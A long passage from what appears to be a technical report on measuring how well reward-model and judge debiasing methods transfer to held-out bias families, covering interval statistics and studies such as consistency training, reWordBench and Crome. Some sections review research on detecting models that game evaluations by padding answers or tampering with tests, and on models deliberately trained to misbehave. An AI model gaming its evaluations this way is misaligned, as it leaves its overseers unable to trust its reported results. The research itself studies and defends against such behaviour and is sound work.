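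The loss function also affects a reward model's results. Zhou and colleagues trained a bias-aware version of Qwen2.5-7B with a contrastive loss, which compares the chosen response with several rejected ones at once. Its rate was 12.2%, against 33.3% for a model trained on ordinary data with a pairwise loss. A model trained on ordinary data with the contrastive loss had a rate of 30.4%, so the fair estimate of the bias-aware data's contribution is 18.2 points rather than 21.1. All of these models were tested on biases that also appeared in the bias-aware training data, so none of these reductions is a held-out result.

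When $b_k$ is the bias sensitivity rate, the two models' rates also have different denominators, because each model has its own set of originally correct judgments. The team can avoid this by computing both rates on the pairs that both models originally judged correctly. It can then analyse the difference pair by pair, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing two language models. If the two models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the paired analysis halves the variance of the difference.

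### Why the family is the sampling unit

Each fold has its own sampling error. In the authority test described earlier, citations overturned about 11 of a Skywork model's 311 correct judgments, a rate of 3.5%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that works with small counts, runs from 2.0% to 6.2%, and more test pairs would narrow it.

More pairs about citations would not show how the method handles flattery, however. Suppose the true reduction varies between families with variance $\tau^2$, individual pairs vary within a family with variance $\sigma^2$, and each of $K$ families has $n$ pairs. If the folds are independent, the variance of the average reduction is

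$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{\Delta}) = \frac{1}{K}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term. The first shrinks only when the team adds families.

Benchmarks with groups of related questions have the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when accounting for shared passages. Here, each bias family corresponds to a passage, but a rotation has only five families.

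Extra pairs within a family add little, as the design effect shows. *GYROval* (2026) applies this formula from survey sampling to language model evaluation. If each family has $n$ pairs and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is $1 + \rho(n - 1)$ times what it would be for independent pairs. With five families, 400 pairs in each and a correlation of only 0.05, the 2,000 pairs are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. With 4,000 pairs per family, the 20,000 pairs are still equivalent to fewer than 100.

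Each bias family should count equally in the average, however many test pairs it has. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), which tests how well language models choose software tools, weights its 49 withheld domains equally by averaging three seeds within each domain and then averaging the domains. JudgeBiasBench's overall rate instead weights each bias by the size of its test set. This makes little difference because the sets are similar in size (26.6% against 27.5% for the Llama base model), but it would matter if the length set had ten times as many pairs as the sycophancy set.

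### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the bias sensitivity rate in each fold of a rotation over five families.

| Held-out family | Control model | Debiased model | Reduction in points | Reduction in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30% | 22% | 8 | 27% |
| List formatting | 32% | 24% | 8 | 25% |
| Sycophancy | 12% | 9% | 3 | 25% |
| Position | 20% | 19% | 1 | 5% |
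| Self-preference | 4% | 3% | 1 | 25% |

Points and percentages lead to different conclusions about self-preference. The method removed a quarter of that bias, as it did for lists, but the bias was small to begin with, so the reduction in points was also small. Percentages are less stable when the control model's rate is low, because one or two verdicts can change them a lot.

The mean reduction is 4.2 points and the standard deviation across families is $s = 3.56$. A 95% t-interval that treats the family as the unit is

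$$\bar{\Delta} \pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}} = 4.2 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{3.56}{\sqrt{5}},$$

or about −0.2 to 8.6. The data are therefore compatible with no average benefit across families of this kind.

Treating the pairs as the unit gives a much narrower interval. If each family has 400 pairs that both models originally judged correctly, and the models disagree on 16% of all these pairs after the biases are injected, the interval is 2.5 to 5.9. With ten times as many pairs, it narrows to 3.6 to 4.8. These intervals are reasonable for the average over these five families, but they don't account for how results might vary in other families.

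If the team merges length and lists because they are closely related, the four reductions are 8, 3, 1 and 1. The mean falls to 3.25, and the interval becomes −2.0 to 8.5. The two largest reductions now count as one, and the multiplier $t_{K-1}$ rises from 2.78 to 3.18 because there are fewer families. A team that decides whether to merge after seeing the results could choose the version that makes its method look better.

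The first interval includes zero even though all five reductions are positive. If each reduction were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would have the same sign one time in sixteen, or 6.25% of the time. With only five families, the signs alone therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

Even the wider intervals describe the average over many families. A developer worried about one unknown bias needs a prediction interval for the next family:

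$$4.2 \pm 2.776 \times 3.56 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}},$$

which runs from about −6.6 to 15.0. On this evidence, the method might make the next bias noticeably worse.

### Why these intervals are only approximate

The t-interval assumes that the folds are independent, but any two folds in a five-family rotation share three of their four training families. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) describes how each piece of data tests one model and helps train the others. An unusual set of length pairs could therefore affect all five results.

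Suppose any two fold results have a correlation of $\rho$. The true variance of the mean is then larger than the usual estimate by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{1 - \rho}.$$

With five folds and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.25, so the interval should be 1.5 times as wide, running from −2.4 to 10.8 in the example. The team can't estimate the correlation from its five results, because a shared error shifts them all together and doesn't change their spread. As O'Connell and Speiser note, Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every kind of data.

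Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much this matters in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, using up to 1,850 datasets. Nominal 95% t-intervals contained the model's performance on a large separate test set only about 70% of the time. The best of six methods left out the division by $\sqrt{K}$, and its intervals contained that performance about 87% of the time. In the example, that method would give −2.8 to 11.2. Roth's folds were random parts of one dataset, whereas bias families differ from one another by design, so the shortfall in coverage may be different for them.

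Alternatives to the t-interval can't make up for having so few families. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small with few clusters, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian model, with a separate success rate for each cluster, gave intervals of the right width. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead gives each cluster a random offset and estimates how much the offsets vary. With five families, either approach would probably depend heavily on its assumptions about how much clusters vary.

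The families are also not a random sample of biases, because researchers study the ones they happened to notice. The t-interval assumes that the families come from one larger population, the same assumption that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz identify behind the inner leave-one-out rule. Adjusting the interval's width cannot correct for this sampling problem.

The rotation also evaluates the debiasing method rather than the final reward model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets of the same kind, not the error of the model trained on the dataset in use. A team that then trains a final reward model on all five bias families has no held-out result for that model.

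### Keeping the training data comparable

Withholding something from a dataset changes the average of what remains. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this can distort the results. If $N$ examples have an average label of $\mu$, removing example $j$ with label $y_j$ leaves a training average of

$$\mu_{-j} = \frac{\mu N - y_j}{N - 1}.$$

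Withholding an example with a higher label leaves a lower average label in the training set. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the training set is 49.5% positive when the withheld example is positive and 50.5% positive when it is negative. A model that ignores its input and predicts minus the average training label would therefore rank every positive example above every negative one, giving an AUROC of 1.

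Real models tend to do the opposite and predict values close to the training average, so their scores come out too low. On random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. The effect was strongest for heavily regularised models, which stay closest to the average, so tuning this way favoured too little regularisation. To correct this, Austin and colleagues remove one more training example, with the opposite label, so that every training set has the same balance of labels. Across 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81.

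A rotation over biases can have a similar problem. Suppose each of five families has 1,000 training pairs, and the longer response loses in every length pair and in half of the pairs in the other families. It then loses in 50% of the training pairs when length is held out, but in 62.5% when any other family is. Training in those four folds pushes the model towards short answers in general. Flattering answers are often longer, so the sycophancy result may look better for that reason alone. Balancing the length family, so that the longer response wins half the time, brings the share to 50% in every fold.

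Like the number of training pairs, the ratio of bias pairs to ordinary pairs should stay the same in every fold. Zhou and colleagues varied this ratio for a reward model. With no bias-augmented responses among the rejected ones, the bias sensitivity rate was 30.4%. With equal numbers of bias-augmented and original rejected responses it was 12.2%, and with four times as many bias-augmented responses it was 11.3%. Agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench, a general benchmark, fell from 62.3% to 58.3% and then 57.1%. If the ratio differs between folds, a difference in their results may come from the ratio rather than the families.

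The distortion Austin and colleagues describe appears when an analyst pools predictions from different folds before scoring them. Because each of a team's five reward models has its own scale and zero, the team should compute the correlation between score and length within each fold and then average the results, rather than pool the raw scores into one correlation.

### What to report

The average is usually the main result reported in domain generalisation, according to the survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024). But in the invented example, no family's reduction is close to the mean of 4.2 points. Length and lists improved by nearly twice as much, and position hardly improved. The team should therefore report every fold, with the control and debiased rates, the number of test pairs and the spread across seeds.

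It should also name the worst fold, because an unknown bias may resemble the family on which the method fails. In the example, the worst fold is position, with a 5% reduction. The worst result needs its own interval, because the lowest of several noisy results is often partly bad luck, and more folds give more chances of a low result.

The team should report general accuracy alongside these figures because neither kind of score predicts the other. Two of the reward models Zhou and colleagues tested were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%. The team also needs more than one benchmark, since the results can conflict. The bias-aware Llama model scored 2.8 points higher than the ordinary one on RM-Bench but 4.0 points lower on JudgeBench. The team should choose its benchmarks before the rotation starts and report the results from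 all of them.

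## Held-out results for language models, judges and detectors

Several research groups have trained a model to resist one kind of bias and then tested it on others. Most did not then swap the training and test biases. They also worked with question-answering language models, generative judges or detectors, not reward models. Their results still give some idea of which biases a method can reduce without training on examples of them.

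### Training against a user's suggestion

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest early test, reported in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses three steps to teach a language model to answer the same way whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with no cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
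2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user who thinks the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

The training doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the model answers C without the cue, it learns to answer C with the cue, even if C is wrong.

The cue points to a random option, so it is sometimes right, and the model can't succeed by rejecting whatever the user suggests.

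Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instruction-following ones. The cues were all suggestions from the user, phrased in many ways. They trained a control model on the same amount of text, but with no cues in the questions. They trained each version eight times and averaged the results. They then tested the models for eight other biases, using question sets that were also absent from training.

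The biased reasoning rate is how much more often the model picks a particular wrong option when a cue points to it. For example, GPT-3.5 picked the wrong option 12.5% of the time without a cue and 35.5% of the time when a user suggested it, so its rate was 23 percentage points. For the "Are you sure?" and position biases, the rate is how often the model changes its answer.

| Bias | Cue | Original | Control | BCT |
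|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | The user suggests an option. | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Are you sure? | The user questions a correct answer. | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Post hoc | The chat already contains a wrong answer from the model, which now has to explain its reasoning. | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong few-shot | An example in the prompt gives a wrong answer to the same question. | 36 | 28 | 10 |
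| Argument | The prompt includes an argument for a wrong option. | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Squares | A black square marks the right option in the examples but a wrong one in the question. | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight | Good bets always pay off in the examples, but not in the question. | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Distractor fact | The prompt gives an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Position | Two responses swap places. | 51 | 48 | 49 |
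| Average of the eight held-out biases | | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT lowered the held-out average by 37%, but the control lowered it by 12%, so nearly a third of the improvement came from further training alone. BCT significantly beat the control on every held-out bias except position. Training with only one phrasing of the user's suggestion lowered the held-out average by 20% instead of 37%.

BCT did not make the model more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, and measured the entropy of the model's answers across them. Entropy is zero if the answer never changes and 1 bit if the answers split evenly between two options. The original model's entropy was 1.01 bits, and both the control and the BCT model had 1.10. GPT-4 had 0.76, so there was room to improve. A method that targets paraphrases directly, such as paraphrase regularisation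 of reward models, might do better.

BCT barely affected accuracy on questions without cues (61.5%, against 61.1% for the control and 62.9% for the original), but accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake. This off-target change is unsurprising for a model that has learned to give less weight to users' errors.

### How much of the 37% comes from similar biases

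"Are you sure?" is a second form of sycophancy, so in a rotation it would share a fold with the suggested-answer bias. Post hoc and wrong few-shot are also closely related because both contain text that presents a particular answer as correct, as Chua and colleagues point out. The next table leaves these biases out. Its figures are this report's calculations from the rounded rates above, not results from the paper.

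| Held-out biases in the average | BCT against original | Control against original | BCT against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 37% lower | 12% lower | 29% lower |
| Without "Are you sure?" | 32% lower | 10% lower | 25% lower |
| Also without post hoc and wrong few-shot | 27% lower | 9% lower | 20% lower |

BCT's effect on an unrelated bias is therefore probably closer to 20% than to 37%. This is still an improvement over the control, with an average reduction of 7.8 points across the five less similar biases (95% t-interval 0.6 to 15.0, treating each bias as one observation).

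The average for all eight biases is 10.8 points (4.7 to 16.8), but the prediction interval for a ninth bias runs from −7.5 to 29.0. Both intervals apply only to training on users' suggestions. Training on black squares instead might give quite different results, which a full rotation would have revealed.

The held-out biases may also have influenced the method. Chua and colleagues chose the learning rate early on, partly for its debiasing effect, and they may have measured that effect on one or more of those biases.

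### Later tests of consistency training

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report the closest retest in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They used BCT to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on the argument bias alone, and held out five others: suggested answer, distractor fact, post hoc, squares and wrong few-shot. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which is so hard that neither model got more than about a quarter right.

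BCT significantly reduced the average held-out bias in Llama, matching the 2024 pattern, but not in GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because that model's post hoc bias got significantly worse. Control models trained without cues stayed close to the original models on most held-out biases, so further training alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The post hoc result may be the most informative of the five, because post hoc may be the only bias that Imran and colleagues fully withheld. They tuned their settings on other questions and left post hoc out of that evaluation, which implies that the other biases could influence the choice of settings. But post hoc was also the only bias that used a two-turn conversation, so the unfamiliar format could explain the result.

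Imran and colleagues also proposed an alternative to BCT, called rate matching. Instead of copying a whole response, the model learns to pick the suggested option equally often with and without the cue. For each question, it produces 128 responses of each kind. Let $p_{\text{cue}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ be the shares that pick the suggested option, and let $T$ be 1 if a given response picks it and 0 otherwise. A response to the question with the cue earns the reward

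$$-(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{clean}})(T - p_{\text{cue}}).$$

If the shares are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't follow it earns 0.14. Once the shares are equal, both earn zero.

Rate matching did about as well as BCT on Llama's held-out biases, and it also reduced the average held-out bias in GPT-OSS-20B. Another drawback of BCT is that the trained models were less likely to mention a cue in their reasoning when it changed their answer. This matters for a generative judge whose reasoning people read, but not for a reward model that returns only a number.

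These results count the questions on which a model switches to the suggested option, with one response per prompt. Some switches happen by chance, since a model guessing among five options would switch to the suggested one on 16% of questions (0.2 × 0.8) without any bias. But switches away from the suggested option were much rarer than switches towards it, so the cues probably caused most of the switches towards it. The retest also left out "Are you sure?" and position, which had the largest and smallest improvements over the control in 2024.

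Two other studies on newer models tested them on new questions but with the same bias used in training, so they are not retests on a held-out bias. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) reduced sycophancy in several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the user suggested an answer in both training and testing. The suggestion was always wrong in the training data, so the models could have learned to contradict the user.

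In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own responses to prompts with the cue, rather than on prerecorded responses. These models adopted a user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% with BCT and 15.4% with no training. Again, the training and test cues were of the same kind.

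Consistency training can also make a bias worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy. One likely reason is that these methods take their targets from the model's own outputs, so a bias already in those outputs can become stronger.

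In the same experiments, consistency training had almost no systematic effect on learned shortcuts, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating. These shortcuts are the closest match to a reward model's biases, which also come from features that happen to correlate with the labels. However, the models had been deliberately corrupted, so ordinary models may respond differently.

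### Training on a false majority

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models against bandwagon bias alone. They added a claim such as "90% of people believe option X is better" to two-option exam questions, and the claim supported the right option half the time. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and tested them on 432 questions from four other subjects. The held-out biases were authority (claims that experts or research support an option), distraction (irrelevant personal details) and position.

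The reward depends on whether the model is right and which option the claim supports, apart from a 0.1 bonus for using the right format.

| The claim supports | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right option | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| The wrong option | 1.5 | −0.5 |

An unsure model should lean against the claim under this reward, although Wang and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to ignore it. Their argument holds only for a model that knows the answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the supported option is right. Choosing that option earns $1.5p - 0.5$ on average, and choosing the other earns $1.5 - 1.8p$, so the supported option is the better choice only when $p$ is above about 0.61. The claim therefore predicts the reward even though it does not predict the right answer.

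The table gives Qwen3-4B's test accuracy. For position bias, the middle columns show accuracy when the correct option comes first, and the last two columns show accuracy when it comes second.

| Bias | Cue favours right option: before | After | Cue favours wrong option: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon (used in training) | 83.8% | 91.9% | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Authority | 82.5% | 87.9% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
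| Distraction | 78.8% | 77.5% | 45.9% | 85.0% |
| Position | 93.2% | 90.4% | 47.7% | 40.9% |

The apparent 39-point improvement on distraction is doubtful because the original model's distraction results are almost identical on the validation and test sets, which contain different questions. One set of figures may be a copying error. Other models improved much less (6.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.9 for Qwen3-8B). If the trained model's figures are right, it was more accurate when the distraction favoured the wrong option than when it favoured the right one, which would fit a model that tends to reject the option a cue favours.

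Training also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions with no cue, from 77.0% to 84.4%. Relative to these baselines, a misleading authority claim lowered accuracy by 3.9 points in the original model and 8.8 points in the trained model. The next table shows the same calculation for the other models on the main test, and for Qwen3-4B on two other sets of questions.

| Model and questions | Accuracy lost to a wrong authority claim: before | After |
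|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, main test | 13.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, main test | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, main test | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, main test | 40.7 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical questions | 33.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, commonsense questions | 53.5 | 42.0 |

The loss shrank in the four cases where it was initially large and grew slightly in the two where it was small. So training on false majorities seems to help with authority bias, but mainly when a model is easily swayed by authority.

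Even this may not count as transfer to a new family, because the bandwagon claims used in training resemble the authority claims. The bandwagon claims include "Experts generally agree on X", and the authority claims include "Field experts recommend option X". Grouping biases by mechanism would have meant withholding both together.

The comparisons suggest that the transfer does not depend on this particular reward. GroupDRO, a general method for handling changes in the data, and invariant risk minimisation reached 75.9% and 78.3% on misleading authority claims and about 85% on misleading distractions. Both matched or beat the new method on authority and matched it on distraction. Rewarding accuracy alone gave results indistinguishable from the original model's. When every training claim supported the wrong option, the model resisted misleading majorities better, but it changed its answer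 far more often when the majority was right. Wang and colleagues did not report a control that trained on questions without claims.

### A bias detector on three new biases

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tests the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, a separate model that checks a judge's verdicts, on biases held out from its training. The detector trained on position, length, bandwagon and sentiment biases, and the test covered authority, confidence and formatting biases, with 500 pairs for each. The figures are the judges' accuracy without and with the detector's feedback.

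| Judge | Authority | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% → 81.2% | 99.0% → 99.0% | 97.6% → 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% → 77.6% | 92.4% → 91.4% | 95.2% → 94.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% → 61.8% | 92.8% → 91.6% | 91.2% → 88.6% |

All three judges did better on authority bias and slightly worse on formatting bias. They already resisted confidence and formatting bias well, so the detector had few errors to fix and many correct verdicts it could overturn. The results for those two biases are therefore only weak evidence against transfer.

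The improvement on authority also needs a control, since a judge that looks at a pair twice may do better whatever feedback it gets. There is a rough one for Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy on authority rose to 80.8% when it simply reconsidered whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict. The trained detector added only 0.4 points to that, or two pairs out of 500. The other two judges gained more, but there is no such comparison for them.

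### One fold cannot rank two methods

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a complete rotation in *RH-Detect*, but over datasets instead of bias families. Their detectors estimate from a transcript the probability that a model gamed its evaluation, for example by padding an answer or tampering with a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five datasets, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each dataset had been held out, with three seeds each. Different datasets can contain the same behaviour, so a detector tested on padding in the held-out dataset may have trained on padding from another.

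| Held-out dataset | AUROC before | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |

Quan and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on one fold, which withheld School of Reward Hacks. The detector reasons about a transcript and gives a probability $p$ that the model gamed its evaluation. Its reward is $1 - (p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the model gamed the evaluation and 0 if not. A probability of 90% gets a reward of 0.99 when $y$ is 1 and 0.19 when $y$ is 0. With one seed, AUROC on the held-out dataset rose by 0.018, which was not statistically significant.

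This result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better than ordinary fine-tuning, which lost 0.140 on the same dataset. The researchers picked this fold because fine-tuning had failed there, so almost any other method would probably have compared well. Fine-tuning gained 0.239 on Jozdien, where how reinforcement learning would have performed is unknown. To match fine-tuning's average gain of 0.036, reinforcement learning would need to gain about 0.040 on average across the other five datasets.

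The single result is also noisy. After fine-tuning, AUROC on School of Reward Hacks had a standard deviation of 0.055 across seeds, three times the reported gain. Part of the gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses with a readable probability rose from 61% to 68%, and unreadable responses received a neutral score of 0.5. Quan and colleagues therefore present the run as a case study.

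Even with six folds, it is uncertain whether fine-tuning helps. A t-interval for its average gain, counting each dataset as one observation, runs from −0.09 to 0.16. The folds had different amounts of training data, from 2,354 examples when School of Reward Hacks was held out to 3,911 when Matonski was. This could have contributed to the poor result, but the Jozdien fold improved the most with only 2,707 examples.

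### Which biases transferred, and why

Similarity to the training bias may explain why some held-out biases fell more than others. In the 2024 results, the three biases most like a user's suggestion fell by 47% against the control, and the other five by 20%. But similarity only loosely predicts the size of the reduction. The post hoc bias, one of the similar three, fell by just 22%, while distractor fact fell by half and squares by 38%, although neither of those two involves anyone claiming that an answer is right.

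Chua and colleagues suggest another explanation for the weak result on position: the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish cues in the content from cues in the structure. This distinction fits the weak results on position and paraphrasing, and the successes on most biases that add text. It doesn't explain why the argument bias fell by only 18% relative to the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that models copy the argument's flawed reasoning instead of just anchoring on its answer. But training on arguments helped with other cues in Imran and colleagues' Llama model, which suggests that the mechanism isn't completely separate.

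The position results may also partly reflect how researchers measured them. In the 2024 test, position was the only bias that involved judging two responses, so the task changed along with the bias. A judge that can't tell the responses apart may change its answer by chance, which would keep the rate above zero even without a bias. Wang and colleagues' test avoided this change of task by reordering the options of ordinary exam questions, but its results were mixed. After training, Qwen3-1.7B kept its answer more often whether the right option came first or second. Qwen3-4B did so when the right option came first (84.1% of the time, up from 66.6%) but not when it came second (36.4%, down from 38.6%).

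Position bias may be hard to correct, even with training examples. The bias detector had trained on it, yet its feedback made all three judges less consistent when the responses swapped places, with Gemma 4 falling from 83.7% to 60.4%. BCT can't train on position bias, because any list of options has an order. A failure on a held-out bias is evidence of poor transfer only if the same method works when it trains on that bias, so a rotation should include that comparison.

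Reward models may be a difficult case if the hard biases are those without separate text to ignore. A user's suggestion can be deleted from a prompt, but length and list formatting are properties of the response itself. In that respect they are more like position and paraphrasing than the cues on which BCT did well.

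## Held-out results for reward models

No published study appears to have run a full rotation over bias families on a reward model. Researchers have instead run one-way tests, in which they train a reward model on one kind of example and measure it on other kinds, but never swap the two. These tests vary in how much of the test set they withhold, from almost all of it to none.

### Training on paraphrases alone

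Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests in *reWordBench*. Their benchmark takes response pairs from RewardBench and alters them in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Many add noise, such as typos, missing words or extra spaces around punctuation. Others add misleading cues. One ends every line of a correct Python program with the comment "# bad" and every line of the wrong program with "# good". Another swaps the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". This swap could cut a leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

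Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model against only one of the 28 alterations, paraphrasing. They reasoned that nobody can list every way a reward model's inputs might change, and that paraphrases are general and easy to generate. They used a set of responses with human ratings, and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response. If $s$ is the rating of response $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ is its paraphrase, the loss is

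$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating, and the second penalises any gap between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. Wu and colleagues mostly used $\alpha = 10$, so a gap of 0.5 adds 2.5 to the loss.

This training did not use the other 27 alterations. Wu and colleagues did not rotate which alterations were held out, for example by training on typos and testing on paraphrases. One of the 27 translates the text into Spanish and back five times, which is close to paraphrasing, so a strict rotation would put the two in the same fold.

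The table shows how many points of accuracy three reward models lost, on average, when the test pairs had one of the held-out alterations. The model in the middle column trained on the same paraphrases as extra rated examples, without the penalty.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 17.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
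| Safety | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, the penalty roughly halved the loss on Chat and on Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtler differences. It reduced the loss by 36% on Safety and by 24% on Reasoning, which covers code and mathematics. Some of this reduction came from the extra data. Compared with the middle column, the penalty reduced the loss by 35% on Chat, 33% on Chat Hard, 22% on Safety and 14% on Reasoning.

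### A smaller drop from a lower start

The penalty also made the reward model less accurate on pairs that nobody had altered.

| Part of RewardBench | Original pairs, ordinary | Original pairs, penalty | Altered pairs, ordinary | Altered pairs, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
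| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs can shrink partly because the reward model gets worse on the original pairs. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 3.1 came from lower accuracy on the original pairs and 4.3 from higher accuracy on the altered pairs. On Chat Hard, lower accuracy on the original pairs accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement. On Safety, the penalty reduced accuracy on both kinds of pair, and the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs.

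Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety did not benefit because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. But they also point out that the data contained no explicit code or arithmetic, and accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs still rose by 3.2 points.

The Chat Hard results leave it unclear why the method works. The drop caused by paraphrasing, the one alteration used in training, barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), while the drop on held-out alterations nearly halved. If the reward model had learned to ignore wording and this had carried over to other changes, both drops should have shrunk. Paraphrasing may erase the subtle differences that decide these pairs, which would make some errors unavoidable. Or the penalty may make scores less sensitive to small changes in general, in which case training on typos might have worked just as well. Swapping the training and test alterations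 would help distinguish these explanations.

Many of the alterations don't really test for bias. One encodes the prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher, so a reward model that picks the wrong response may just have failed to decode the question. The alterations closest to a bias are misleading code comments, swapped answer formats, and the inclusion of the correct response in the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. On this last alteration, the drop shrank as Wu and colleagues increased $\alpha$. None of the 28 alterations pairs a flattering or padded response with a better one, so the results provide little evidence about those families of bias.

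The more robust reward model was also somewhat better at choosing responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the robust model's choices to the ordinary model's, with a win rate that reached 59% across all the experiments. To check that the judge was not simply favouring longer responses, Wu and colleagues compared only responses whose lengths were within three tokens of each other. The win rates were then 58% and 57%, and 52% when they instead trained a language model on the chosen responses. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% could easily be due to chance.

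### Crome: training on changes in quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that starts with what a reward model should value rather than what it should ignore. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies five attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to give the better version in each of these causal pairs a higher score.

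The method also uses neutral pairs, which take two answers to one question and attach them to an unrelated question. Suppose one answer lists the benefits of exercise and another describes them in prose. If the question is now about filing a tax return, both answers are useless, so the correct verdict is a tie. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, the loss on a neutral pair is

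$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

It is lowest (about 0.69) when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when either answer scores 2 points higher.

This pair can discourage a bias towards lists without anyone having to name list formatting. Two answers to the same question may differ in length, layout, tone and features no researcher has thought of, and labelling them a tie discourages the reward model from using any of these differences. Srivastava and colleagues also make neutral pairs from the causal pairs. A clearer answer is often longer, so the causal pairs alone could teach the reward model to favour length.

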